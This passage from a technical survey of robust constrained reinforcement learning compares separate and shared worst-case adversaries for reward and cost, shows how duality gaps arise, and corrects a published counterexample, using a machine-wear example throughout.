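The meaning of δ can differ between papers. Russel and colleagues use the same formula but call δ the confidence level, and they set it to 0.9 in their 2020 experiments. Taken literally, the formula then guarantees only a 10% probability that the set contains the true model. This may just be a notation error, but the intended 90% would require a larger set.

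In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn an uncertainty set from samples and build a "shield", a filter that restricts which actions a learning system may take. Here too, if the set contains the true model with a given probability, the shield keeps the system safe with at least that probability.

All of this assumes that the data come from the process the policy will face. If the engineers observed a new switch and the operator uses an old one, 1 − δ does not apply to the old switch. Ganguly and colleagues raise a related objection for cases where other people respond to the policy. When a self-driving car tries to merge into a busy lane, another driver may block it if it is aggressive or speed up if it hesitates. They argue that a fixed set of models around an estimate cannot capture such reactions, so they represent the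 other driver as an adversary with its own policy.

### An expected cost says little about a single run

C(π,P) is an average over runs, and individual runs can have a higher cost. In the machine example, most of them may. A run stays within the wear budget of 17/9 only if its discounted rest is at least 1/9, which depends entirely on whether the machine rests in the first three steps after the start. If it rests in any of them, the discounted rest is at least 1/8, and otherwise the total is at most 1/12.

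With x = 8/17 and p = 0.75, a running machine rests at the next step with probability 2/17. The probability that it never rests in three steps is (15/17)³, so about 69% of runs exceed the budget, although the policy satisfies the constraint for every plausible model. Even with the best plausible switch, 27% of runs exceed it. No run can exceed the budget by more than 1/9, so this may not matter much for wear, but it would matter if exceeding the budget meant a crash.

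Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead define safety as keeping the probability of a bad run below a limit in every plausible model. Their shield starts with the total probability of violation that the user accepts and tracks how much of this allowance is left. It permits a random choice of actions only if, in the worst case, the expected allowance at the next step is no larger than the current one. If the machine's operator wanted at most half of the runs to exceed the wear budget, a stationary policy would have to try to rest with probability at least 0.83, and its guaranteed reward would drop from 1.7 to about 1.53.

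The strictest version requires every possible run to stay within the budget. Ganguly and Ghosh show that this is equivalent to requiring that, at each point of every possible run, the policy can still guarantee the constraint in expectation from there on, counting what has already happened. This requirement can greatly reduce the reward. In one of their examples, which has no uncertainty about the model, a risky action gives a utility and reward of either 1 each or 0 each, with equal probability, and a safe action gives a utility of 1 and no reward. If the expected utility must be at least 0.5, the policy can take the risky action and earn an expected reward of 0.5. If every run must reach a utility of 0.5, the policy can take only the safe action, and the reward is zero.

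For the machine, no policy can meet the strictest version of the constraint. Even if the operator always tries to rest, the first three attempts may all fail, which happens in 42% of runs when p is 0.75.

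## Are separate worst cases too pessimistic?

One objection to separate adversaries is that the world has only one transition model. A switch that fails 25% of the time can't also fail 75% of the time, but the formulation uses 25% to evaluate the reward and 75% to evaluate the wear. If the operator tries to rest with probability 8/17, reward and wear are both 1.7 when p = 0.25 and both 17/9 when p = 0.75. The formulation combines a reward of 1.7 with wear of 17/9, which no plausible machine would produce, so it seems to penalize the policy for two bad outcomes when at most one can happen.

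Bokrantz and Fredriksson (2013), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization*, make this objection for problems with several objectives. Their example is proton therapy for prostate cancer, where the planner wants the right dose in the tumour and as little as possible in the rectum. The patient may lie slightly out of position, so they use 27 scenarios: no shift, and shifts of 1 cm in each direction along one, two or three axes. Any shift moves the beam relative to both the tumour and the rectum. A plan that gives each objective its own worst shift therefore guards against the patient lying in two places at once. They argue that it "sacrifices quality under errors that can occur in practice" to do so.

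### What a fixed policy can promise

Whether the objection applies depends on what the operator wants to promise. Suppose the promise is a reward of at least v and a cost of at most d, whatever the true model is. Stated with one common model at a time, this is

for every P in the uncertainty set: V(π,P) ≥ v and C(π,P) ≤ d.

The cost half of the promise holds for every plausible model exactly when the highest cost is at most d, and the reward half holds exactly when the lowest reward is at least v. The joint promise is therefore logically equivalent to the two separate ones, and the highest v we can promise with any policy is the optimum with separate adversaries. Someone who rejects using two models and instead checks both conditions in each plausible model will accept exactly the same policies.

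In the machine example, the operator can't promise more than 1.7 at x = 8/17 because p may be 0.25, and can't choose a smaller x because p may be 0.75. Only one of these can be true, but the operator has to choose x without knowing p. The two figures are limits rather than a forecast, which would use a single model for both quantities. At p = 0.5, both are about 1.79.

Bokrantz and Fredriksson treat constraints in the same way. They count a solution as robust only if it is feasible in every scenario, so they intersect the scenarios' feasible sets before considering the objectives. Their complaint is about objectives that the planner still has to trade off against each other. A fixed limit on the rectal dose, by contrast, would have to hold for the shift that is worst for the rectum, even if another shift is worse for the tumour.

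*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) justifies separate worst cases on the grounds that changes in the environment can affect the objective and the constraints independently, for instance through estimation errors. The argument above doesn't need independence, since separate worst cases give the right answer even though the machine's reward and wear depend on the same p. When the effects are independent, a single model can be worst for both quantities, so the two limits can occur together. *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017) notes that the separate and joint definitions of robustness coincide when the uncertainties in the objectives are independent.

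### Splitting between constraints and within them

The same equivalence is a basic fact of robust optimisation, the general study of decisions that must work for every value in an uncertainty set. In the static version, the decision-maker fixes everything before learning the data. For a decision x and constraints g₁, …, g_m,

g_i(x,u) ≤ 0 for every i and every u in U

means the same as

max over u in U of g_i(x,u) ≤ 0 for each i.

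People call static robust optimisation "constraint-wise" because each constraint has its own worst case. One can also write an uncertain objective as a constraint, because maximising the worst-case reward is the same as maximising a number t subject to t ≤ V(π,P) for every P.

Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, illustrate this with two constraints, x₁ + d₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ + d₂ ≤ 0. The unknowns d₁ and d₂ are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so they can't both be 1. But x₁ and x₂ must be chosen before d₁ and d₂ are known, so they have to satisfy the constraints in every possible case. The case (d₁, d₂) = (1, 0) requires x₁ ≤ −1, and the case (0, 1) requires x₂ ≤ −1. Both x₁ and x₂ must therefore be −1 or lower, even though the two cases can't happen together.

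Within a single constraint, however, separate worst cases do change the answer. Gorissen and colleagues give the constraint

|x₁ − ζ| + |x₂ − ζ| ≤ 2 for every ζ between −1 and 1.

The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 satisfies the constraint because the two distances, 1 − ζ and 1 + ζ, always add up to 2. Every point of the form (θ, −θ) with θ between −1 and 1 is also feasible. Now suppose we rewrite the constraint using two fixed numbers, y₁ and y₂, and require that y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and that y₁ ≥ |x₁ − ζ| and y₂ ≥ |x₂ − ζ| for every ζ. If ζ were known, the two versions would be equivalent. When ζ is unknown, the point (1, −1) needs y₁ = 2 to cover the distance at ζ = −1 and y₂ = 2 to cover the distance at ζ = 1. These add up to 4, so the point is no longer feasible, and the only feasible point left is (0, 0).

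Gorissen and colleagues advise against splitting the uncertainty in one constraint across several, unless the parts depend on unrelated unknowns. A reward guarantee and a cost budget are already separate requirements, so giving each its own worst case doesn't split a constraint. The objection that separate worst cases are too pessimistic holds when reward and cost enter the same requirement.

### Sums of reward and cost

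Suppose each unit of wear leads to a repair bill of 1, and the operator cares about profit, V − C. The profit is zero for every p. Separate worst cases at x = 8/17 give 1.7 − 17/9, or about −0.19, a loss that no plausible switch can cause. In general,

min over P of [V(π,P) − λC(π,P)] ≥ min over P of V(π,P) − λ · max over P of C(π,P),

and the difference between the two sides is pure pessimism if the combined quantity is what matters. Ratios have the same problem. The machine always earns exactly 1 per unit of wear, but dividing the worst reward by the worst wear gives 0.9.

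The solution is to use a single adversary for the combined reward r − c, as Bossens does for the penalised score. If there is also a wear budget, profit and wear are again separate requirements, each with its own worst case.

### Comparisons with another policy

A company may want a new policy only if it does at least as well as the current one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximise the improvement over this baseline policy π_B under the worst common model:

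max over π of min over P of [V(π,P) − V(π_B,P)].

The usual test instead requires the new policy's lowest reward to be at least the baseline's highest. In the paper's example, both policies pass through a state with very uncertain transitions, and the new policy makes a better choice in a state whose transitions are known. The new policy earns 11 or −9, depending on the model, while the baseline earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 under both models, but the usual test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. If the uncertainty is large, the baseline can fail the test even when it is compared with itself.

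The same thing happens with costs. If the rule for the machine were "no more wear than the current policy", which has x = 8/17, a policy with x = 0.5 would satisfy it for every plausible p, because more attempts to rest always reduce wear. Using separate worst cases would mean comparing the new policy's highest wear, about 1.88, with the current policy's lowest, 1.7, and rejecting the new policy. The original budget of 17/9 avoids this problem because it is the same in every model.

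*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a common model for one-off decisions such as whether to treat a patient. It shows that, if any rule is allowed, the best one by this criterion keeps the baseline's decision wherever the range of plausible treatment effects includes zero, meaning the data don't settle which decision is better.

Using the same model for both policies makes the comparison harder to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst model for a given pair of policies is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular. The adversary has to choose one set of transition probabilities for both policies, and a choice that hurts the new policy may hurt the baseline just as much. The problem becomes tractable if the transitions under the baseline are known, because the baseline's reward is then a constant. They assume this as an approximation because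 the data often come from running the baseline. In a simulated customer-interaction problem, averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the baseline much more than the usual test did when there were few samples.

### Decisions that can wait

The equivalence assumes that the decision-maker commits before learning the model. Gorissen and colleagues show what happens otherwise with a small problem, maximising y₁ + y₂ subject to a₁y₁ ≤ 1 and a₂y₂ ≤ 1, where the vector (a₁, a₂) has length at most 1. Someone who chooses y₁ and y₂ first must allow for a₁ = 1 and for a₂ = 1, and gets 2. Someone who sees the vector first can get at least 2√2, or about 2.83, because a₁ and a₂ can't both be 1. Similarly, if the machine's operator learned p before choosing x, the guaranteed reward would rise from 1.7 to 17/9. The objection is easiest to believe if one imagines choosing the policy after seeing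 the model.

Bertsimas, Na and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*, study how much it helps to know that unknowns in different constraints are related, or "coupled". Their introductory example is a supply chain with two stores, each with demand between 0 and 1. Shipping a unit costs 100 from the source to a centre and 200 from a centre to a store. The first centre can supply either store, and the second can supply only store 2. The table gives the lowest guaranteed cost.

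| What is known about demand | All shipments fixed in advance | Shipments to stores wait for demand |
|---|---|---|
| Each store needs between 0 and 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Also, the total is at most 1.5 | 600 | 450 |
| Also, store 2 needs 0.5 to 0.75 more than store 1 (no limit on the total) | 450 | 450 |

If all shipments are fixed in advance, the limit on total demand does not reduce the amount the company must ship, because either store may still need a full unit. If the company can choose the second leg after demand is known, it can send 1 unit to the first centre and 0.5 to the second, then direct the goods to whichever store needs them. The information in the last row helps even when all shipments are fixed in advance, because store 2 needs at most 1 unit and store 1 therefore needs at most 0.5.

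Bertsimas and colleagues prove that in static linear problems with uncertain demands, coupling the demands can reduce the cost only if it shrinks the range of an individual demand. If one range shrinks to half and another stays the same, the new cost is between half the old cost and all of it. In adaptive problems, where some decisions wait until the demands are known, the shape of the whole set of possible demands also matters. With m uncertain demand constraints and a convex set, waiting can cut the cost to as little as 1/m of the static cost, and a two-store example reaches that limit.

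Their experiments follow the same pattern. In supply chains with 25 stores, they limited the length of the demand vector (the square root of the sum of squared demands). The limit helped static plans only when it was below 1, the most any one store could need, but it could help adaptive plans up to a value of 5. In a problem where stores can ship stock to each other after demand is known, a cap on total demand gave static plans no advantage, while the saving for adaptive plans grew with the number of stores.

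In a portfolio problem with no adaptive decisions, requiring common factors such as the interest rate to be the same for every asset raised the guaranteed return. The experiment had started with a slightly different uncertainty set for each asset, so a common factor had to lie in all of those sets at once, which narrowed its range. Although this result seems to favour the objection, the constraints did not have to share a worst case. Bertsimas and colleagues say explicitly that different constraints can still have different worst cases, even if the unknowns in them must be equal.

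For the machine, everything known about p should go into one set. Suppose p is between 0.4 and 0.85 according to wear records and between 0.25 and 0.75 according to output records. Using the first range for wear and the second for reward would require x = 40/51, or about 0.78, and guarantee a reward of only 1.55. But there is only one p, so it must lie between 0.4 and 0.75. With that range for both, x = 8/17 is enough and the guaranteed reward is 1.75. Reward and wear still have different worst cases within the combined range.

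A policy that uses the history also adapts in a sense. For example, the operator might try to rest the machine more often after several failures. The equivalence still holds, because π stands for the whole rule, including its reactions. Within each worst-case calculation, the same model p has to produce both the failures that the operator observes and the wear that follows, unless the adversary may change the model during a run, as in Ganguly and Ghosh's example.

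### Pessimism from rectangular sets

Worst cases can also be too pessimistic because a rectangular set leaves out any link between the probabilities in different states. This is true whether or not reward and cost share an adversary.

Suppose the machine's worn switch also has to restart it after a rest. The operator always tries to restart a resting machine, and the attempt fails with probability q. Then

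V = C = 2(2 − q) / (2 − q + x(1 − p)),

which reduces to the earlier formula when q = 0. A real switch is equally sticky in both directions, so q = p. If the operator always tries to rest the running machine, reward and wear then lie between 1.4 (at p = 0.25) and 1.67 (at p = 0.75). But if p and q can each take any value from 0.25 to 0.75, the adversary can make the switch stick when stopping the machine and work well when restarting it. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, wear rises to 1.75. The reverse choice lowers the reward to 1.25. If the wear budget were 1.7, this policy would be safe with every real switch, but the rectangular set would rule it out.

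A shared adversary doesn't remove this pessimism. The cost-worst rule would evaluate reward and wear under a single model, but that model would still have p = 0.75 and q = 0.25. Grand-Clément has a similar example with only a reward, in which one parameter controls two states. The worst value of that parameter is 0 if the process starts in one state and 1 if it starts in the other, so when both starts are equally likely, no single value can be the worst for both.

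Researchers accept this pessimism mainly because general uncertainty sets are computationally hard to handle. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes using sets that are rectangular by state-action pair as common practice for this reason, although uncertainties in real problems are often correlated.

Checking a finished policy can be much easier than finding the best one. If everything depends on one unknown number p, as with the worn switch, one can calculate the policy's wear across the range of p and use the highest value instead of the rectangular bound. This would show that the policy above meets a budget of 1.7. But with many linked unknowns, the range becomes too large to search this way.

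## How does the choice affect the duality gap?

Separate adversaries and the adversarial multiplier pose the same original problem, which for the machine has an optimum of 1.7 at x = 8/17. (Policies in this section are stationary unless the text says otherwise, as in most of this literature.)

The two formulations diverge when an algorithm sets λ before it chooses the policy. With separate adversaries, a policy's score at a given λ is

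S(π,λ) = min over P of V(π,P) − λ(max over P of C(π,P) − d).

With the penalty-worst model, it is

T(π,λ) = min over P of [V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d)].

In both cases, each λ ≥ 0 has a highest score that any policy can reach, and the dual optimum is the lowest of these scores. The same original problem therefore has two duals, each with its own duality gap. Wang et al., Ma et al. and Kitamura et al. study the dual of S, while Bossens's Robust Lagrangian leads to the dual of T.

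### The shared adversary has the larger gap

As with a known model, the charge can only raise the score of a policy that stays within budget, so the dual optimum of S is at least the original optimum. T is never lower than S, because an adversary who must use one model for both quantities can do no more damage than two adversaries with a model each. Hence

original optimum ≤ dual optimum with separate adversaries ≤ dual optimum with the penalty-worst model.

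The milder adversary produces the larger duality gap because a dual optimum is an upper bound on what the operator can guarantee, and a milder adversary only makes that bound looser.

For the machine, the score with separate adversaries is

S(x,λ) = 4/(2 + 0.75x) − λ(4/(2 + 0.25x) − 17/9).

The score's slope in x is positive when λ exceeds 3((2 + 0.25x)/(2 + 0.75x))² and negative when λ is below it. That threshold falls as x grows, so once the score starts rising it keeps rising, and its maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1. Never trying to rest (x = 0) scores 2 − λ/9, and always trying (x = 1) scores 16/11 + λ/9. Both equal 19/11 at λ = 27/11. At any other λ, one of them is above 19/11, so 19/11 is the dual optimum.

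With the penalty-worst model, the best policy jumps at λ = 1 instead. The highest score is 2 − λ/9 for λ < 1 and 16/9 + λ/9 for λ > 1, so its minimum is 17/9, at λ = 1.

| Problem | Optimum | Duality gap | Optimal λ | Best x at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.7 | – | – | 8/17 |
| Dual, separate adversaries | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | 3/110 ≈ 0.027 | 27/11 ≈ 2.45 | 0 or 1 |
| Dual, penalty-worst model | 17/9 ≈ 1.889 | 17/90 ≈ 0.189 | 1 | any |

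Neither dual identifies x = 8/17 as the single best policy. With separate adversaries, this policy scores 1.7 at every λ because its worst-case wear exactly equals the budget, and some other policy always scores at least 19/11 (about 1.73). With the penalty-worst model, all policies tie at λ = 1.

Suppose an algorithm always picks the best policy for the current λ, then raises λ if that policy exceeds the budget and lowers it if the policy is under budget. With either score, the algorithm will keep switching between never trying and always trying. If we stop it and keep the last policy, that policy either exceeds the budget or guarantees a reward of only 16/11.

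Both gaps shrink as the engineers learn more about the switch. If p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, they are about 0.004 and 0.023, and if p is known they are zero.

### A counterexample with a wrong number in it

Ma and colleagues describe their two-state process, on which the machine is based, as the first example of a nonzero gap. They solve it for any discount factor and any range of failure probabilities. Write p₁ and p₂ for the lowest and highest plausible p, k for (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), and ρ for the minimum discounted rest. Their results, slightly rearranged, are

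original optimum = 1/(1 − γ) − kρ / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − γ)ρ),

dual optimum = 1/(1 − γ) − kρ · (1 + γ(1 − p₂)) / (1 + γ(1 − p₁)),

where the dual is the one with separate adversaries. Both formulas are correct as long as some policy can guarantee that much rest. With γ = 0.5, p between 0.25 and 0.75, and ρ = 1/9, they give 1.7 and 19/11.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with ρ = 1, for which the formulas give 1/2 and −5/11, and they report a gap of 21/22. But ρ = 1 is the unattainable minimum mentioned earlier. Their expression for the required probability of trying to rest gives 8, which is impossible, so no policy meets the constraint. The original and dual optima are then both −∞, and there is no meaningful gap.

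The sign of the published gap also suggests an error. The paper defines the gap as the original optimum minus the dual optimum, which can never be positive in a maximisation problem. With ρ = 1/9, the gap is −3/110, or 3/110 under the usual convention. The theorem that the gap can be nonzero still holds, but the gap in this example is much smaller than the published number.

This gap is also close to the largest possible for this machine. The gap is zero at ρ = 0, where the operator never has to rest the machine, and at ρ = 2/9, where the operator must always try. Between these values it peaks at about 0.0273, near ρ = 0.106. So the gap appears only where the best stationary policy has to randomise.

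Ma and colleagues add that an algorithm based on multipliers could still find the best policy when the gap is nonzero. This could happen with the machine. At λ = 2.43, the slope of S in x is zero at x = 8/17, and the worst-case wear there is exactly on budget, so an algorithm that follows slopes would not change x or λ there. However, x = 8/17 has the lowest score of any x at that λ, so small steps that raise the score lead away from it, and an algorithm that starts nearby will not normally settle there.

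### Why the usual proof breaks

Kitamura and colleagues outline how the standard argument works for a single known model. Since the budget d equals a constant charge of (1 − γ)d at every step, reward, cost and budget can be combined into one reward per step,

r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d).

The score is then linear in λ and in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures form a convex set. Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions for swapping a maximisation and a minimisation, therefore shows that it makes no difference whether λ or the policy is chosen first. With separate adversaries, this argument does not apply, because reward and cost may come from different models and no single occupancy measure gives the score.

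Wang and colleagues had earlier pointed to another obstacle. They constructed an example in which the policies' occupancy measures, each taken under that policy's own worst-case model, do not form a convex set. They had at first expected the duality gap to be zero, as it is when the model is known, and concluded from the example only that the proof for a known model does not carry over. Ganguly gives the same loss of convexity as the reason the gap may persist even if some policy is strictly within budget.

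The machine shows that a gap can arise without this loss of convexity. Its reward-worst model is p = 0.25 for every policy, so the occupancy measures behind the worst-case rewards all belong to one ordinary Markov decision process and form a convex set. The same is true of the wear, with p = 0.75. But the same average can correspond to different policies in the two sets. Averaging the occupancy measures of never trying and always trying gives that of the policy x = 8/19 under p = 0.25, and that of x = 8/17 under p = 0.75. The operator has to choose one x for both. With x = 8/19, the worst-case reward is 19/11, but the worst-case wear is 1.9, which is over budget. With x = 8/17, the wear is on budget, but the reward falls to 1.7. This fits Kitamura and colleagues' explanation better than the one based on convexity.

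We can also see the gap by plotting each policy's worst-case wear against its worst-case reward. The points form a curve from (16/9, 16/11) for always trying to (2, 2) for never trying, and the curve lies below the straight line between its ends. With a known model, the points would fill a convex region. At the budget of 17/9, the reward is 1.7 on the curve and 19/11 on the line. The slope of the line is 27/11, the optimal multiplier.

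If one model is worst for both reward and cost under every policy, both gaps are zero. The robust problem is then the ordinary constrained problem under that model, and that problem has no gap. The penalty-worst dual can't exceed the dual for that model, so every value in the chain is equal. This happens in the earlier variant where the machine's budget limits downtime instead of wear. The gap comes from a conflict between the two worst cases, so it tends to appear in the problems where the choice between shared and separate adversaries matters.

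### Drawing the policy at random

Zhang and colleagues remove the gap by letting the operator draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and follow it to the end. They define the worst-case value of a mix as the average of its policies' worst-case values, as if the adversary saw the result of the draw. The reward and cost of a mix are then linear in the probabilities of the draw. On the plot, mixing fills in the space between the curve and the straight line. They prove that the gap is zero for mixed policies if at least one mixed policy satisfies the constraints with some margin.

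For the machine, the best mix is an even chance of never trying and always trying. Its worst-case wear is the average of 2 and 16/9, which is 17/9. Its worst-case reward is the average of 2 and 16/11, which is 19/11, the same as the dual optimum with separate adversaries. If the operator may draw from all stationary policies and at least one is strictly safe, the best mix always reaches this dual optimum, so the gap is the worst-case reward the operator would gain by drawing a policy at random at the start.

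Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of policies. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current λ and then adjusts λ. Its output is drawn uniformly at random from all the policies found so far. These policies switch endlessly between x = 0 and x = 1, so keeping only the last one would be useless, but the mixture gives the right answer.

The mix satisfies the constraint for every plausible model when wear is averaged over the coin flip. But one of its two policies never rests the machine, so its wear is 2 in every plausible model. If the coin selects that policy, the operator knows it is over budget. This may be acceptable if the coin is flipped again for every run, as Zhang and colleagues assume. A company that flipped once and installed the selected policy on all its machines would have an even chance of putting the whole fleet over budget.

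For single runs, the mix is hardly worse than the best stationary policy. With p = 0.75, about 71% of its runs exceed the wear budget, compared with 69% for x = 8/17. The main difference is that the operator can identify the mix's bad runs in advance.

Ma and colleagues object that the random draw redefines the problem, because the classical definition lets a policy randomise at each step but not commit to a draw at the start. That description fits stationary policies, but a policy that can use the whole history can imitate the draw by randomising its first choice and basing later choices on it.

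Such a policy can also respond to failed attempts, each of which suggests a sticky switch. Suppose the operator decides at the start, with probability 5/9, to keep trying until the first success and then never try again, and otherwise never tries at all. This policy makes more attempts on the machines that need them. Trying until the first success gives an expected discounted rest of 1/5 if p = 0.75 and 3/7 if p = 0.25. With probability 5/9 of trying, the worst-case wear is exactly 17/9 and the guaranteed reward is 37/21, or about 1.762. This reward is higher than any stationary policy or mix of stationary policies can guarantee.

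If all history-dependent policies are allowed, the gap with separate adversaries disappears whenever at least one policy is strictly safe. Choosing at random between two such policies is equivalent to following a third history-dependent policy. The third policy's worst-case reward is at least the average of theirs, and its worst-case cost is at most the average. The problem therefore has the convexity that ordinary duality theory requires. Ma and colleagues' counterexample depends on the restriction to stationary policies. That restriction is common because a policy that depends on the whole history may be very hard to find or even to store.

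### What the larger gap measures

The gap with the penalty-worst model has a different meaning. Suppose the uncertainty set is rectangular by state, convex and compact (that is, bounded and including its own boundary). Then

dual optimum with the penalty-worst model = min over P of { max over π of V(π,P), subject to C(π,P) ≤ d }.

The right-hand side is the reward the operator could guarantee if told the model before choosing a policy. The gap is therefore the value of knowing the model. This identity doesn't seem to have a standard reference, but it follows in two steps from known theorems.

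First hold λ fixed. What remains is a robust Markov decision process with no budget, so the order in which the policy and the model are chosen makes no difference:

max over π of min over P of [V − λ(C − d)] = min over P of max over π of [V − λ(C − d)].

This is not obvious, because minimax theorems don't apply directly to the total reward, which is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the model. One of Grand-Clément's proofs applies Sion's theorem to a single step from a single state, where the expected value is linear in each of the action probabilities and the next-state probabilities when the other is fixed. Rectangularity then allows the results for separate states to be combined.

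Next, minimise over λ. The order of two minimisations never matters, so we can put the one over P on the outside. For each P, what is left inside is

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d)],

which is the dual of an ordinary constrained problem with a known model. Its gap is zero, so it equals the best reward within the budget under P. With finitely many states and actions this is linear programming duality, which requires only that some policy is within budget under P. If some model has no such policy, both sides of the identity are −∞. (Where a minimum over models does not exist, the greatest lower bound takes its place.)

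For the machine, an operator who knows p can always choose x to put the wear exactly on budget, and the reward is then 17/9 whatever p is. This explains the third value in the chain. The penalty-worst dual is little help in choosing x because the right x depends on p, and the dual in effect assumes that the operator knows p.

The identity can fail if the uncertainty set is not convex. In the earlier example of the machine with two buttons, only one of which works, and a wear budget of 1.4, the set contains only two models. If the operator knows which button works, the best reward within the budget is 1.4 in either case, so the right-hand side of the identity is 1.4. But an operator who doesn't know and uses a stationary policy can do no better than press each button half the time, which gives wear of 1.6. Raising λ then makes every policy's score arbitrarily low, so the dual optimum is −∞.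 Adding the models in between restores the identity, because in one of them each press of either button works with probability one half, and no policy can meet the budget there. If the set is rectangular by state-action pair, Grand-Clément's result does not need convexity.

An algorithm that reports the penalty-worst dual optimum as its guaranteed reward therefore overstates the guarantee. For the machine, it would report 1.889, whereas the best safe stationary policy guarantees 1.7. Allowing policies with memory does not close this gap. The operator cannot tell a good switch from a sticky one before first trying to rest, so the expected discount weight w of the step at which that happens is the same for both. If p = 0.75, the expected rest is at most 2w/9, so a safe policy needs w to be at least 1/2. If p = 0.25, the first attempt alone then gives an expected rest of 0.375w, which is at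 least 0.1875. No safe policy, with or without memory, can therefore guarantee a reward above 1.8125.

Indirect evidence also suggests that this gap cannot vanish in general. For a rectangular set, dynamic programming handles the penalty-worst problem at each fixed λ. However, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even a near-optimal policy for the robust constrained problem can be NP-hard.

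### A strictly safe policy does not close the gap

Optimisers often rely on Slater's condition, which requires some solution to satisfy the constraints with room to spare. With an uncertain model, the condition can take two forms. Wang and colleagues assume that one policy has a margin ζ > 0 in every plausible model:

there is a π such that C(π,P) ≤ d − ζ for every P.

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, let the policy depend on the model:

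for every P there is a π such that C(π,P) ≤ d − ζ.

In their August 2025 version, Bossens and Nitanda write that their condition implies a zero duality gap. This is true for each model separately, as used in the second step of the derivation above, but not for the robust problem under either form of the condition. An operator who always tries to rest the machine keeps the wear at or below 16/9 for every plausible p, which is at least 1/9 below the limit, yet both gaps are positive.

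The larger gap is the relevant one for their method. They write the original problem with an adversarial multiplier, but their algorithm searches for the worst model at the current λ. Their first convergence theorem compares policies by their penalised cost at the current multipliers, whereas the original objective also takes the maximum over multipliers. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the algorithm finds a good policy for a given λ. Extending that claim to a solution of the original problem would require the gap to be zero.

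Slater's condition does limit the optimal λ. In Wang and colleagues' setting, where rewards and utilities per step lie between 0 and 1, the optimal multiplier is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)). A policy with margin ζ scores at least λζ, which for large enough λ exceeds anything a policy can score at λ = 0, so a very large λ cannot be the minimiser. For the machine, the limit is 36, well above the optimal value of 27/11, but it gives an algorithm a bounded range to search.

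Bossens and Nitanda's form looks weaker, since having a safe policy for each model is generally easier than having one for all of them. With a single constraint, however, their other assumptions remove the difference. They require the uncertainty set to be convex and rectangular, so if it is also compact, Grand-Clément's theorem applies to the cost alone:

min over π of max over P of C(π,P) = max over P of min over π of C(π,P).

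If every model has a policy with a cost of at most d − ζ, the right-hand side is at most d − ζ. The left-hand side is then also at most d − ζ, so a single policy meets the cost limit d with margin ζ in every model.

With two constraints this no longer works. Suppose the machine must keep its wear at or below 17/9 and its output at or above 1.82. An operator who knows p can choose x so that wear and output are both 1.85, which strictly satisfies both constraints, so Bossens and Nitanda's condition holds. If the operator does not know p, no policy that keeps wear within its limit can guarantee an output above 1.8125, so no policy, with or without memory, satisfies both constraints for every plausible p.

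## When does dynamic programming still work?

Both duals fix the multiplier λ and then maximize a score over policies. Dynamic programming can find the maximizing policy for the penalty-worst score T, but not in general for the separate score S.

### Reward and cost under one model

For a given policy and model, V and C are averages over the same runs, so we can combine them step by step:

V(π,P) − λC(π,P) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λc(s_t, a_t) ) ].

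The right-hand side is the total reward in a process with reward r − λc at each step and no cost. As Bossens points out, this relies on reward and cost having the same discount factor. We can add the constant λd at the end.

Finding the best policy against the penalty-worst model therefore means maximising the worst-case total of r − λc, which is a robust Markov decision process without a budget. If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state-action pair, the robust Bellman equation holds with the new reward:

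v(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ · min over q of Σ_{s′} q(s′) v(s′) }.

Having more than one constraint causes no difficulty. Each constraint gets its own multiplier λ_i, and the reward becomes r − Σ_i λ_i c_i. Bossens and Nitanda use this combination with the signs reversed because they treat the reward as a cost too.

For the machine at λ = 2, each running step scores 1 − 2 = −1 and each resting step scores 0. As before, v(rest) = 0.5 · v(run), and since λ is above 1, the operator tries to rest and the adversary sets p = 0.75. The equation becomes

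v(run) = −1 + 0.5 · (0.75 · v(run) + 0.25 · 0.5 · v(run)),

which gives v(run) = −16/9. Adding λd = 34/9 gives a score of 2, the same as before for an operator who always tries.

The results in Grand-Clément's notes still apply, so one deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and one model is worst for that policy from every starting state. A large λ makes the values larger, but each round of value iteration still shrinks the error by a factor of γ, so the number of extra rounds grows only with the logarithm of λ.

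### Reward and cost under two models

With separate adversaries, evaluating a given policy is still easy. Let v(s) be its worst-case reward from state s and w(s) its worst-case cost. Each has its own robust equation. If the policy takes action a in state s, subtracting λ times the second equation from the first gives

v(s) − λw(s) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ [ min over q of Σ q(s′)v(s′) − λ · max over q of Σ q(s′)w(s′) ].

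To write a Bellman equation, we would have to compute the bracket from the combined values v − λw alone. This works if the same q gives both the minimum and the maximum. Otherwise, we need v and w separately, and these depend on what the policy does later. Ganguly gives the same reason for why robust value iteration does not work on the combined value.

In the machine example, suppose the operator is considering one attempt to rest now and has already settled on a later policy. Under that policy, a running machine has worst-case reward v and worst-case wear w. A successful attempt replaces the next running step with a rest, and a resting machine earns and wears half as much from then on. After discounting, the attempt lowers the total by (1 − p)/4 of its later value. With p = 0.25 for reward and p = 0.75 for wear, the operator loses 3v/16 of reward and saves w/16 of wear. The attempt is worthwhile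 if

λ > 3v/w.

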